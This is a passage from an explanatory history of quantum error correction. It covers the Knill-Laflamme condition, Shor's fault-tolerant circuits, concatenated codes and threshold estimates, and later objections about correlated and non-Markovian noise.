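each of which tests bits and signs together, so the code does not split into one part for bit flips and another for phase flips. The IBM group's route, in *Mixed State Entanglement and Quantum Error Correction*, began with two people who share noisy entangled pairs and want to extract a smaller number of clean ones. Some procedures for doing this convert directly into error-correcting codes.

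A counting argument suggests that correcting any single-qubit error takes at least five qubits. Each of n qubits can have an X, Y or Z error, so there are 3n + 1 cases to distinguish, including no error. A code with one logical qubit has n − 1 stabilizers and so 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible syndromes. Five qubits give 16 cases and 16 syndromes, while four give 13 cases and only 8 syndromes. But this argument works only if different errors need different syndromes, and in Shor's code phase flips on three different qubits share one, so ruling out four qubits takes a stronger argument.

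### The condition every code must meet

Knill and Laflamme (1997), in *A Theory of Quantum Error-Correcting Codes*, supplied that argument as part of a general theorem, which the IBM group also found. Take any code and any list of errors E₁, E₂ and so on. The code can correct all of them perfectly if, and only if,

P E_i† E_j P = c_ij P for every pair of errors on the list.

The operator P projects a state onto the code, and † marks the adjoint of an operator. X, Y and Z are each their own adjoint. The number c_ij may depend on the two errors but not on the encoded state.

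The equation makes two demands. No pair of errors may make an encoded 0 overlap with an encoded 1, since no measurement could then separate them reliably. The errors must also treat the encoded 0 and 1 alike, so that

⟨0_L|E_i† E_j|0_L⟩ = ⟨1_L|E_i† E_j|1_L⟩.

Otherwise the damage itself would carry information about the data.

This is the right condition because an error can be undone only if the environment gains no information about the encoded state ψ. If it did, it would in effect have measured the data, and nobody could undo that by acting on the qubits alone. When the environment causes an error, its own state changes, and that change is a record of what happened. The numbers ⟨ψ|E_i† E_j|ψ⟩ determine everything that anyone could learn by examining the environment afterwards. Under the condition, these numbers equal c_ij whatever ψ is, so the environment may hold a full record of which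 error occurred but no information about ψ.

The bit-flip code fails this test for phase flips. A Z error on the first qubit multiplies |000⟩ by +1 and |111⟩ by −1, so no single number c fits both. An environment that causes such errors therefore gains information about whether the encoded value was 0 or 1.

Knill and Laflamme also proved that a code that corrects a list of errors corrects every weighted sum of them. *Error Correction for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2022) calls this discretization perhaps the theorem's most important consequence. Because the condition depends only on the code and the noise, researchers can use it to determine whether recovery is possible before they know how to do it.

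The theorem that allows a five-qubit code also rules out a four-qubit code that corrects any error on any one qubit. The two errors in the condition can affect different qubits, so if such a code existed, the environment could take any two of the four qubits and still have no information about the encoded state. The other two would then have to contain all of it. But the same argument applies to any pair, so they would also contain none. With five qubits there is no contradiction, because three remain after the environment takes two.

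A code that corrects one error at an unknown position can also correct the loss of two qubits at known positions. This helps with decaying ions, which had worried Plenio and Knight. Preskill replied that a simple circuit can detect when an ion has left its two qubit levels. The experimenter then replaces that ion with a fresh one, leaving an error at a known position, which ordinary correction handles easily.

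The theorem guarantees perfect recovery only from errors on the list, and no code can correct every error, so how much a code helps depends on how often other errors occur. If each qubit in Steane's code suffers an error with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of two or more errors is at most about 21p². An error rate of 0.1% per qubit then gives a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000. The failure rate would be much higher if errors tended to affect several qubits together.

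### Landauer's undetectable errors

The codes resolved Landauer's original objection. Measuring the syndrome and undoing the error restores a slightly wrong state to the right one, which is what he had meant by restandardizing. It also dissipates heat, as he had said any such process must. The ancillas accumulate a record of past errors, and erasing that record so they can be reused transfers entropy to the surroundings.

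At a conference in December 1996, Landauer acknowledged the progress but asked why small gate errors wouldn't accumulate in an encoded computation, as they do in an analogue machine. Preskill tried to answer him there. A code detects errors because they push the state out of the set of valid encoded states. But a computer has to change its data on purpose, and a gate on an encoded qubit could go slightly too far and leave it in another valid state, close to the intended one. Every check would pass, because the code doesn't specify which gate the programmer wanted.

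Preskill began with the simplest gate, which is supposed to do nothing. Suppose it disturbs every physical qubit a little, so that each would show a flip with probability ε. In a code like Steane's, reaching a different valid state takes flips on at least three qubits, in the right places. If the flips are independent, the probability of this is of order ε³, or about seven in a million for bit flips in Steane's code when ε is 1%. Preskill noted that a wrong repair is more likely. Two flips can look like a single flip on a third qubit, so the correction flips that qubit too and leaves the code in the wrong valid state. The probability of this is of order ε², or about 0.2% in the same example.

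For gates that change the state, he pointed out that a computer can safely perform only a discrete set of operations on encoded qubits. A slightly faulty version of one of these operations falls outside the set and mostly pushes the state out of the code, where the checks can detect it. Programmers can still approximate any rotation by combining many gates from the set.

This answer depends on how the machine carries out its gates. If it decoded the qubit, rotated it and encoded it again, a rotation of the wrong size would produce the undetectable error that Landauer described, and his objection would rule out that design. Preskill's gates instead act on the physical qubits separately and never decode the data.

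Preskill's estimate also assumes independent errors, but a badly set laser pushes every qubit the same way. Steane had analyzed such a case for three qubits that protect against phase errors. If each qubit picks up an unwanted phase x, his formula implies that correction leaves the encoded qubit with an average phase of about x³/2. At a thousandth of a radian per step, an unencoded qubit goes completely wrong in about 3,100 steps, while the encoded qubit would take about six billion with perfect correction after every step.

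### What the codes assumed

All these results assume that the correction itself is perfect. Steane stated that encoding and correcting must not introduce more errors than they remove, and he expected meeting this requirement to be "a severe technological challenge". Knill and Laflamme ended their paper by saying they did not believe error-free operations were a realistic assumption for large computations.

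The hardware of 1995 was far from good enough. The most direct way to run a round of checks on Shor's code uses one ancilla for each check and 24 two-qubit gates, 12 for the parities and 12 for the signs. Calderbank and Shor noted that the best gates demonstrated by then were less than 90% accurate. At that accuracy, each round would introduce more than two faults on average, and the code can correct only one.

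Better gates would improve those numbers, but nobody knew how much better they had to be, or whether any fixed level of accuracy would be enough for a computation of unlimited length. Haroche and Raimond's objection that checks and repairs add errors of their own therefore still stood. The codes also protected only stored data, so a computer that decoded its qubits to work on them would leave them exposed to errors during every gate.

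## The threshold theorems of 1996–1998

The first quantum codes worked only if the repair circuit was perfect, which no real circuit is. A round of checks on Steane's seven-qubit code takes 24 two-qubit gates, and a fault in any of them can damage the data. In May 1996 Shor worked out how to run such checks on faulty hardware so that they remove more errors than they add. His method could not support computations of unlimited length, but by the end of the year several groups had extended it to do so and proved the first threshold theorems.

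### How one fault becomes two errors

*Quantum Accuracy Threshold for Concatenated Distance-3 Codes* (Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, 2005) uses "fault" for a place in a circuit where a gate goes wrong and "error" for a damaged qubit in a code block. Steane's code can repair one error per block, so the circuits around it have to prevent any single fault from causing two errors in the same block.

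The simple parity check, in which several data qubits act in turn on one ancilla, does not do this. A controlled-NOT passes bit flips from control to target, but phase flips from target to control. The ancilla is the target, so a phase flip on it spreads to every data qubit it interacts with afterwards. If a fault flips the ancilla's phase halfway through a check on four qubits, the two remaining gates put phase flips on two data qubits, which is more than the code can repair.

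A fault can also make the ancilla's measurement result wrong. This does no harm until someone uses the result to apply a correction to a qubit that had no error.

### Shor's fault-tolerant scheme

Shor's *Fault-tolerant quantum computation* (1996) solved both problems. He thanked Landauer and Unruh in it for their skepticism, which had partly motivated the work.

His first step was to give each data qubit in a check its own ancilla qubit, so that a phase flip on one ancilla can reach only one data qubit. The ancillas cannot simply start in |0000⟩, because measuring them would then read the data qubits one by one. Shor started instead from

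(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2,

which physicists call a cat state, after Schrödinger's cat. Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit turns it into an equal superposition of all the four-bit strings with an even number of 1s. Each data qubit then acts on its own ancilla through a controlled-NOT, and the experimenter measures the four ancillas. The result is a random string, but the number of 1s in it is even if the check passes and odd if it fails. Nothing else about the data shows up in the string.

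Preparing a cat state is risky too. One fault can produce (|0011⟩ + |1100⟩)/√2, and its two wrong bits would become two phase errors in the data. Shor therefore compared pairs of qubits in the cat state before using it, and discarded it if any pair differed. Discarding it wastes only time and fresh qubits, since the cat state does not yet hold any data. To guard against wrong answers, he repeated the measurement until the same syndrome came up several times in a row. Preskill, in *Reliable Quantum Computers*, explains that two matching results are enough for the seven-qubit code. A round of checks then uses 24 ancilla qubits instead of six, and it takes at least two independent faults to ruin the block.

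The computer also has to perform gates without decoding its qubits. For some gates this is easy. Applying a Hadamard gate to each of the seven qubits in Steane's code applies a Hadamard to the encoded qubit. To perform a controlled-NOT between two encoded qubits, the computer applies seven ordinary ones, each from a qubit of one block to the matching qubit of the other. Physicists call such encoded gates transversal. A fault in one of these seven gates can damage at most one qubit in each block, and the next round of correction can repair both.

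Unfortunately, the gates that Shor could perform this way all belong to a set called the Clifford group, and an ordinary computer can simulate any circuit made only of those. He needed at least one more gate, and he chose the Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. No transversal version was available, so he moved the difficult part of the gate into an ancilla. Three encoded ancilla qubits start in the state

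(|000⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩)/2,

in which the third qubit is 1 only when the first two are. The computer compares the first two data qubits with the first two ancilla qubits. If both pairs match, the third ancilla qubit now holds the value that decides whether the Toffoli gate should flip its target. If a pair differs, the result shows which easy gates will put things right. A few more transversal gates and one more measurement complete the operation.

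To prepare the ancilla, the computer puts three encoded qubits into an equal superposition of all eight values. This is also an equal superposition of the state above and the same state with its third qubit flipped. The computer uses a cat state to measure which of the two is present, and flips the third qubit if it finds the second. It can repeat this measurement as often as necessary, because a failure at this stage doesn't affect the data.

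Adding the Toffoli gate makes the set universal, meaning that combinations of its gates can approximate any quantum operation. Shor points to the Solovay–Kitaev theorem, which guarantees that the length of these combinations grows only as a power of the logarithm of the precision.

### The limit of one large code

To run longer computations, Shor used larger codes. A code that corrects t errors fails only if t + 1 of them accumulate before the repair finishes, which is very unlikely if t is large and errors are rare. But larger codes also take longer to check. In Shor's scheme the number of steps in a round of checks grows as t⁴. If each step causes an error with probability ε, the probability that the block fails is roughly

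(t⁴ε)^(t + 1).

Making t larger helps at first, but once t⁴ε approaches 1 it does more harm than good. Preskill calculates that the best choice of t is about ε^(−1/4)/2.7, which gives a failure probability of about exp(−c ε^(−1/4)), with c around 1.5. The computer can therefore run about

exp(c ε^(−1/4))

gates before a failure becomes likely.

Without correction, an error rate of 10⁻⁴ allows about 10,000 gates. With correction, the formula gives over two million gates at that error rate and about 10⁶⁴ at an error rate of 10⁻⁸. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these numbers show only the trend. Going from a billion gates to a trillion requires an error rate about three times lower with correction, compared with a thousand times lower without it.

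Still, a long enough computation will exceed the limit of any given hardware. In the 1998 review *Quantum Computation*, Aharonov objects that Shor's assumption is not physically reasonable, because the error rate is a property of the machine and doesn't fall for longer programs. Shor recalls that he had wanted to prove a threshold theorem but had not managed to.

### Codes within codes

The missing step was concatenation, the same nesting that protects a classical bit with 3ᵏ copies. Each of the seven qubits in a block of Steane's code can itself be encoded in a block of seven, which makes 49 physical qubits, and each of those can be encoded again in the same way. The machine checks the smallest blocks most often, so the work of correction grows much more slowly than with one large code.

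Suppose each operation has a fault with probability p, independently of the others. With one level of encoding, an encoded gate fails only if two faults occur close enough together to put two errors in one block. If there are A pairs of places where this can happen, the gate fails with probability of about

p₁ = A p².

The number A depends on the code and on the circuits for checking and repair, but not on the length of the computation, because the machine removes errors at regular intervals.

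Encoding is worthwhile if A p² is smaller than p, which means that p must be below 1/A. At the next level, the encoded gates play the part of the physical ones, so

p₂ = A(A p²)² = A³p⁴.

Writing p_th for 1/A, the error rate after k levels is

p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2ᵏ).

If p is below p_th, the fraction in brackets is less than 1, and each new level squares it. For example, suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁴ and the hardware has an error rate of 10⁻⁵:

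| Levels of encoding | Physical qubits per block | Error rate per gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹² |
| 4 | 2,401 | 10⁻²⁰ |

The first level of encoding cuts the error rate by only a factor of ten, but the fourth cuts it by a further factor of 100 million. If the hardware's error rate were 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead, twice the threshold, three levels of encoding would raise it to about 2.6%.

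The error rate also depends on how far below the threshold the hardware is. At half the threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁵, four levels give an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The block still needs 2,401 qubits, but that rate is 100 billion times higher than in the table.

A computation of T gates needs an error rate below about 1/T per gate. Solving for the number of levels gives a block size of about

7ᵏ ≈ [log(p_th T) / log(p_th/p)]^2.8,

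where 2.8 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. The cost is polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows as a power of the logarithm of T. In the example, three levels are enough for about 10¹² gates and four for about 10²⁰. The second computation is 100 million times longer, yet it needs only seven times as many qubits per block and no better hardware.

The overhead grows slowly but is still large, because every level replaces each gate with a whole circuit of gates, checks and ancillas. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, put the size of that circuit, in qubits and steps combined, at roughly a thousand per level, which they called "quite daunting in practice". Gottesman, in his 2007 overview, also titled *Fault-tolerant quantum computation*, warns that concatenation often needs 1,000 or more physical qubits for each logical one at plausible error rates.

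### Counting the ways to fail

The argument so far shows that a threshold exists, but not that anyone could build hardware good enough to meet it. Preskill remarked that if the required error rate had turned out to be 10⁻²⁰, the prospects for quantum computing would have been dim. The threshold is 1/A, so we find it by counting pairs of faults.

Preskill gives a simplified count for Steane's code, in which the cat states are perfect and only controlled-NOT gates fail, each with probability p. The checks for bit flips use 12 of these gates, so each attempt goes wrong with probability about 12p. The machine repeats the checks until two results agree, and the probability that two faults occur before then is about 5 × (12p)², or 720p². Checking for phase flips as well doubles this to 1,440p². Faults in the encoded gates themselves add more pairs of faults. Correcting errors after every eight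 gates works best, and gives a total of 684p² per gate and a threshold of about 0.15%.

That number is too optimistic, because cat states also have faults and data qubits decay while they wait for them. Preskill's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) included these effects and estimated a threshold of about 10⁻⁴ per gate if waiting qubits are nearly error-free, or about 10⁻⁵ per time step if errors in waiting qubits dominate. Preskill's later *Fault-tolerant quantum computation*, from December 1997, uses Steane's more efficient method of checking for errors. A crude count with that method gives 6 × 10⁻⁴ for both kinds of error, although Preskill expected a full analysis to lower it.

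Knill and colleagues counted much more cautiously. They included every pair of faults that might cause a failure and found at most 337,195 pairs for an encoded controlled-NOT and the corrections around it. That gives a threshold of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. Allowing for errors in waiting qubits raises the number of pairs to 743,215 and lowers the threshold to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Including the extra operation they needed for a universal set of gates lowers these thresholds to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.

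The Caltech estimate and this one differ by a factor of ten or more for the same seven-qubit code, largely because of how pessimistically each group counted. Figures like Knill and colleagues' are lower bounds on the threshold, so hardware with error rates below them should work if the assumptions hold, and hardware with somewhat higher rates may work too.

### Who proved what

Several groups reached the threshold result within a few months. According to Preskill, Knill and Laflamme showed in August 1996 that concatenation gives a threshold for storing quantum information, and the Caltech group quickly realized that combining it with Shor's gates would give one for computation. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek (1996) stated the theorem that October in *Accuracy Threshold for Quantum Computation*. For some constant δ, any algorithm designed for perfect gates can run on gates with errors up to δ and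 reach any desired accuracy, with polylogarithmic overhead.

In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Error Rate*, the computer scientists Aharonov and Ben-Or gave a proof of the threshold theorem that first appeared in November 1996. They put the threshold at about 10⁻⁶ in the best case. Their machine corrects errors using only noisy quantum gates, so it needs neither measurements during the computation nor a classical computer to interpret them. This was useful for designs based on nuclear magnetic resonance, where measuring qubits partway through a computation is hard. They also proved that a threshold exists for a single line of qubits in which only neighbours interact.

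Alexei Kitaev, a physicist then working in Russia, found another method in the same year. In the codes he invented, each check involves only four qubits, however many errors the code can correct. Each check therefore needs only one ancilla, because a fault on it can spread errors to only a few data qubits, and the code can tolerate those errors. Knill and colleagues thought his method less efficient and its thresholds "substantially worse".

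These results rest on different assumptions about noise:

| Work | Noise model | Threshold per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Aharonov and Ben-Or, 1996 | Independent faults, extended to correlations that fall off exponentially with distance and time | About 10⁻⁶ at best |
| Knill and colleagues, 1997 | Any k chosen operations all fail with probability at most pᵏ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ with errors in waiting qubits |
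| Kitaev, 1996 | Independent faults | Lower than that of Knill and colleagues, by their account |
| Caltech group, 1996, reported by Preskill | Independent errors, with bit flips, phase flips and both together equally likely | About 10⁻⁴ for gates or 10⁻⁵ for waiting qubits (estimates) |
| Aliferis and colleagues, 2005 | Faults at independent random places, each doing the worst possible damage | At least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ |

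The 2005 proof filled a gap for codes that correct only one error per block. Aharonov and Ben-Or's argument, like Kitaev's, applies to codes that correct at least two, which can tolerate one error left over from an earlier step and one new fault. Steane's seven-qubit code corrects only one, so an encoded gate with a single fault can fail if its input already contained an error. Whether a gate works then depends on the gates before it, and the simple argument from one level to the next fails. Aliferis and colleagues point out that Knill, Laflamme and Zurek had asserted without proof that their count gives a valid threshold for codes of this kind. The other proofs had already established that a threshold exists, but the figures for the seven-qubit code lacked a complete proof for about eight years.

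They solved this by grouping each encoded gate with the corrections before and after it. The encoded computation is reliable as long as no group contains two faults that together cause harm. They used a computer to rule out the many harmless pairs, which, along with more efficient circuits, raised their threshold to about thirty times the 1997 value of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. Ben Reichardt independently proved a similar theorem around the same time.

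De Wolf notes that the threshold depends on the noise, the code and the available gates. Gottesman reports that simulations commonly give thresholds about ten times higher than proofs do. Some simulated schemes reached thresholds of 1% to 5% by preparing huge numbers of ancillas and discarding most of them, which required millions or billions of physical qubits per logical qubit. For qubits on a flat grid that interact only with their neighbours, the best simulation in 2007 gave 0.7% and the best proof 0.002%. Gottesman expected the true values to lie in between, because simulations can miss important kinds of failure and proofs rely on cautious simplifications.

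### What the theorems assume

A threshold theorem assumes that the error rate stays constant as the machine grows. If adding qubits makes every gate less reliable, the extra errors might always outweigh the protection from a larger code. Preskill gives the example of ions that all share one trap. Their gates work through a vibration common to the whole group, so the error rate could rise with the number of ions. A large ion-trap computer would therefore have to use many small traps or some other modular design.

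The errors must also be only weakly correlated. When Preskill assumes an error rate of 10⁻⁵, he means that two particular qubits both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The whole gain from encoding comes from that squaring. If a single event often damages two qubits in the same block, the failure rate of the block is proportional to p instead of p², and further levels of encoding may not help. Knill and colleagues don't require strict independence. They allow some correlation as long as k particular operations fail together with probability at most pᵏ. Physicists and mathematicians have disagreed about whether real hardware would satisfy such conditions.

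Errors that always push in the same direction are a separate difficulty because their amplitudes add up, so the probability of failure can grow as the square of the number of gates. Knill and colleagues showed that their method also works for many such errors, with the same numerical threshold, but the threshold then applies to the error's amplitude rather than its probability. Probability is the square of amplitude, so an amplitude of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to an error probability of only 10⁻¹². Preskill and Gottesman expected such errors to largely cancel in a real computation, though Gottesman acknowledged in 2007 that no rigorous analysis supported this.

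The machine has to work on many qubits at once. Qubits decay while they wait, and if the machine could correct only one block at a time, each block would wait longer as the machine grew. Past some size, errors would accumulate faster than it could correct them.

Fault-tolerant computation also needs a constant supply of fresh ancillas, since used ones hold a record of past errors. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved in 1996 that efficient fault tolerance is impossible without a way to prepare clean qubits during the computation. Preparing them all at the start would not work, because they would pick up errors while waiting.

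Most of the schemes rely on a fast, reliable classical computer to work out the correction from each syndrome. If it is too slow, the qubits decay before they can be corrected. Aharonov and Ben-Or's proof shows that such a computer is not strictly necessary, and Gottesman reports that doing without it seems to lower the threshold only a little.

The usual estimates also assume that a gate can act on any two qubits, however far apart. Gottesman wrote that he knew of no hardware that met all the common assumptions, but that none was completely necessary. A machine that doesn't meet one of them can often compensate with a lower error rate or more qubits, although theorists had by then studied few of these trade-offs in combination.

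Finally, the guarantee covers computations that begin with known data, such as a number to be factored. If the input is a qubit in an unknown state, a fault during encoding can corrupt it before the code protects it, and no later check can detect the error. The machine can then preserve the encoded state for any length of time, but no more accurately than it was first encoded.

### The skeptics' ceiling and the threshold

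In August 1996, Haroche and Raimond published an estimate that, for gates using ordinary optical transitions, the relaxation time could be at most about 3 × 10⁶ times the gate time. The threshold theorems gave a standard for judging this limit.

If relaxation were the only source of error, each gate would fail with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. That is roughly a third of the 10⁻⁶ threshold that Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated, below Knill and colleagues' figure of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, and far below the Caltech estimates. The ceiling that Haroche and Raimond calculated therefore did not rule out a machine with error correction.

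Such a machine would still have been enormous. By their estimate, factoring a 400-bit number needs a ratio of at least 4 × 10¹¹, or an error rate of at most about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² per gate. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and a physical error rate a third of that, the concatenation formula gives a logical error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after three levels and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ after four. Four levels are therefore needed, and each logical qubit would take 2,401 physical qubits, not counting ancillas.

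This comparison is rough. The ratio describes how one qubit loses energy, while the threshold has to cover every kind of error in every operation, including measurements and badly timed laser pulses. The ratio was also a theoretical best case, far beyond any gate demonstrated by then, and it does not show whether neighbouring qubits would fail independently, as the theorems largely require.

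## The objection from correlated noise

After the threshold theorems were proved, critics of quantum computing focused on the assumption that errors on different qubits are nearly independent. Some doubted the theorems themselves, while others accepted the mathematics but thought real noise would not meet its conditions. Critics and supporters also disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

### What independence is worth

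On a panel in December 1996, Preskill said that weak correlation between errors is "a very strong assumption, and an essential one". An error rate of 10⁻⁶ is valuable because, if errors are weakly correlated, two should hit the same block with a probability of only about 10⁻¹². He said only experiments could show whether the qubits in a block can be separated from one another well enough for this to hold.

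Steane's seven-qubit code illustrates the effect of correlated errors. The block contains 21 pairs of qubits, so if each qubit fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, two fail together with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Suppose a disturbance also damages two qubits at once with probability 10⁻⁹. It is a thousand times rarer than an error on a given qubit, but it makes the block fail about fifty times as often. Reducing the independent error rate tenfold would make independent double errors a hundred times rarer but leave the correlated one just as frequent. A larger code could correct this double error, but not a disturbance that damages more qubits than the code can handle. Events that damage many qubits therefore have to be much rarer than events that damage a few.

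Preskill suggested that a designer could lay out the machine so that the qubits in a block aren't neighbours. A local disturbance would then damage only one or two qubits in each block.

Systematic errors are correlated in time. Because they always push in the same direction, their amplitudes add up instead of partly cancelling. Preskill estimated that in the worst case this lowers the threshold from ε to about ε², for example from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. He thought engineers could do much better, because they can find and remove the cause of a systematic error.

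### Dyakonov's search for the ideal part

The physicist Michel Dyakonov doubted that quantum error correction would be so easy. In *Quantum Computing: A View from the Enemy Camp* (2001), he pointed out that no magnetic field in a real device has exactly the right strength, so a given operation will produce the same error every time. Five years later, in *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?*, he argued that it was premature to call the threshold theorem proven.

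Dyakonov compared the proofs to designs for perpetual motion machines, which work on paper because a part deep inside is treated as immune to thermal noise, such as a valve that lets only fast molecules through. The machine would run even if the valve worked perfectly most of the time and failed otherwise. He argued that the usual noise model makes a similar assumption by treating a gate as perfect with probability 1 − p. A real two-qubit gate depends on 16 continuous parameters, all of them always slightly wrong, and it introduces correlated errors in the two qubits.

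This is a fair criticism of the simplest noise model, but the more general proofs do not require any gate to be perfect. Any real gate can be written as the intended operation plus a remainder, and these proofs require only that the remainder be small. A single gate can also cause correlated errors in the two qubits it acts on, but in a fault-tolerant circuit those qubits usually belong to different blocks, so each block receives one error, which it can correct.

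Dyakonov also argued that a large computer would crash almost at once. With N encoded qubits and an error probability of ε² for each physical qubit, he counted about N²/2 ways for two errors to occur, each with probability ε⁴. He concluded that Nε² must be much less than 1, so a million encoded qubits with an error rate of 10⁻⁶ would probably fail within one step. But most of those pairs are in different blocks, where each error is correctable. With the three-qubit code he was using, only three pairs per block cause an uncorrectable error, so the probability of failure per step is about 3Nε⁴, or three in a million.

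He also argued that small errors grow exponentially, as they do in a gas of colliding balls. Quantum gates do not amplify errors in this way, because they leave any two states exactly as distinguishable as before. According to *An introduction to reliable quantum computation* (2011), the accuracy of a noisy circuit falls at most linearly with its size, even when the noise is correlated over time.

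Still, some proofs assume that certain components are perfect. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation For Local Non-Markovian Noise*, Terhal and Burkard assume that fresh ancillas start in exactly the right state and that each measurement is recorded without error. Other proofs allow slightly faulty ancillas. Assuming perfect records is a mild idealisation, since ordinary computers store bits very reliably.

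Dyakonov ended with a challenge to list all the operations needed to preserve a single qubit, so that anyone could simulate them on a PC with every part imperfect. He predicted that the qubit would not survive. Steane had already simulated error correction and confirmed the theorem, but his program tracked only the errors and not the full quantum state, a shortcut Dyakonov considered questionable.

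### Alicki and the memory of the environment

Robert Alicki, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, based his objection on the theory of open systems, which describes how a quantum system exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Early threshold proofs assumed Markovian noise, in which the environment has no memory of earlier gates, but real environments do have a memory. *Dynamical description of quantum computing*, by Alicki, Horodecki and colleagues, gives the example of the electromagnetic vacuum, whose correlations fade only as 1/t⁴. The noise at any moment then depends on earlier gates, so the algorithm shapes the errors and can spread them over many qubits.

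Alicki, Lidar and Zanardi, in *Internal Consistency of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction*, sharpened this into a claim that three standard assumptions conflict: fast gates, a steady supply of cold ancillas, and memoryless noise. They knew of only two rigorous ways to derive memoryless noise from the underlying physics, and each rules out one of the other two assumptions.

One derivation of noise without memory requires a hot environment. In thermal equilibrium at temperature T, the environment gives a qubit an energy E at e^(−E/kT) times the rate at which it absorbs E from the qubit. Noise without memory has to be equally strong at all the relevant frequencies, which makes the two rates nearly equal, so kT must be much larger than E. But a qubit in such an environment soon warms up, and keeping ancillas cold requires kT to be much smaller than E. If kT is ten times E, a qubit ends up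 in the higher state about 47% of the time, which makes it useless as an ancilla.

The other derivation works at any temperature if the qubits interact only weakly with the environment. The memory effects then average out, but only over times much longer than the qubit's natural period of oscillation. The controls have to change slowly compared with that period, but a fast gate finishes in about one period.

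Slower gates would reduce the memory effects without removing them. Alicki and his coauthors argued that longer computations can tolerate fewer such errors per gate, so the gates would have to become slower as the problem grew. The threshold theorem assumes fixed gate times. They answered the objection that trapped ions already combine fast gates with apparently memoryless noise by saying that they knew of no experiment precise enough to settle the matter. A computation of a billion gates needs fewer than one uncorrectable error in 10¹⁰ gates.

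Their argument gives good reason to think that exactly memoryless noise is an idealisation. But the argument threatens quantum computing only if error correction cannot handle small memory effects, and other theorists had begun to prove that it can.

### Theorems for noise with a memory

Terhal and Burkard let the environment retain all information indefinitely, but assumed that each qubit has its own local environment and that two of these environments interact only while their qubits do.

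They treat the qubits and the environment as one large quantum system and write its evolution as a sum of histories, each with faults in particular places. When the environment has a memory, different histories can interfere, so they have to add amplitudes instead of probabilities. But every fault requires the environment to act on a qubit. If λ is the maximum strength of that interaction (in units where ħ = 1) and t is the time a gate takes, each additional fault contributes a factor of about λt. When λt is small enough, the histories with too many faults for the code to correct add up to very little, even if the environment has a memory.

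For an encoded gate with m places where a fault can occur, they proved that the computation works if

λt < 1/(e m(m − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

With m = 1,000, this limit is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. The corresponding threshold for independent errors is 2/(m(m − 1)), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. But λt is roughly an amplitude, so the comparable error probability is its square, only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

In *Comments on Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation for Local Non-Markovian Noise*, Alicki objected that the theorem's condition amounts to an error probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² per gate, the square of the usual threshold. Preskill had estimated that systematic errors would also square the threshold. Both estimates are this strict because they let amplitudes add up in the worst possible way. Terhal and Burkard replied that real environments have finite memory, so they did not expect their method to give the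 best possible threshold.

They also extended the proof to small groups of qubits that share an environment, such as ions in one trap. They could neither prove nor rule out a threshold for an arbitrary environment shared by the whole machine. In 2005, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill removed the restriction on how different parts of the environment interact, but still assumed that two qubits affect each other directly only when a gate acts on them.

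### Noise that reaches across the machine

Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, dropped that assumption as well. In their model every pair of qubits may interact all the time, including through the environment. For each qubit i, they add up the strengths of its unwanted interactions with all the others and require

t × Σⱼ ‖Hᵢⱼ‖ < η₀,

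where Hᵢⱼ is the unwanted interaction between qubits i and j, ‖Hᵢⱼ‖ is its maximum strength, and η₀ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the machine.

In a machine that can grow without limit, the sum stays finite only if the interaction weakens fast enough with distance. In D dimensions, the number of qubits at distance r grows as r^(D − 1), so the interaction has to fall faster than 1/r^D. On a flat chip, that means faster than 1/r². The interaction energy of two small magnets falls as 1/r³, which is fast enough on a chip but just too slow in a three-dimensional block. The interaction also has to be weak.

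The weakness condition is severe because one interaction can damage two qubits in the same step. Two faults may then contribute only one factor of η, the left-hand side of the condition above, so each fault has an effective strength of about √η. Aharonov and her coauthors started from a threshold of about 10⁻⁵ for ordinary local noise, so they could guarantee success only for η below about 10⁻¹⁰. Since η is again an amplitude, this corresponds to an error probability of about 10⁻²⁰, far below the 10⁻⁶ per gate that Preskill had called a reasonable target.

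They called their estimate discouraging but "probably much too pessimistic". The proof assumes that all the harmful histories reinforce one another, which is unlikely in practice, and it ignores any benefit from keeping the qubits of a block far apart. The theorem is more useful as evidence that quantum computing can tolerate long-range noise in principle than as a guide to how good the hardware must be.

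The proofs also assume that gates work in parallel, that fresh ancillas are available, and that interactions have a maximum strength. Alicki, Lidar and Zanardi objected that the last condition fails for many standard models of an environment. Light and the vibrations of a solid can in principle hold unlimited energy, so their interactions have no maximum strength. Terhal and Burkard had already acknowledged this difficulty. They could get a finite bound by assuming that the environment is kept cold, but the bound depended heavily on the highest frequency in the model. In 2009 Hui Khoon Ng and Preskill proved a threshold theorem for environments with Gaussian fluctuations, which include the usual models of light and vibrations. Its condition depends on the spectrum of the noise instead of its maximum strength, and is less sensitive to very high frequencies.

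No theorem covers every kind of correlated noise, and error correction fails against some kinds. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (Staudt, 2011) describes a proof by Avraham Ben-Aroya and Amnon Ta-Shma that codes cannot perfectly correct conditional errors, in which the damage to one qubit depends on the state of others. The threshold theorems exclude such cases by assuming a limit on how strong the correlations can be.

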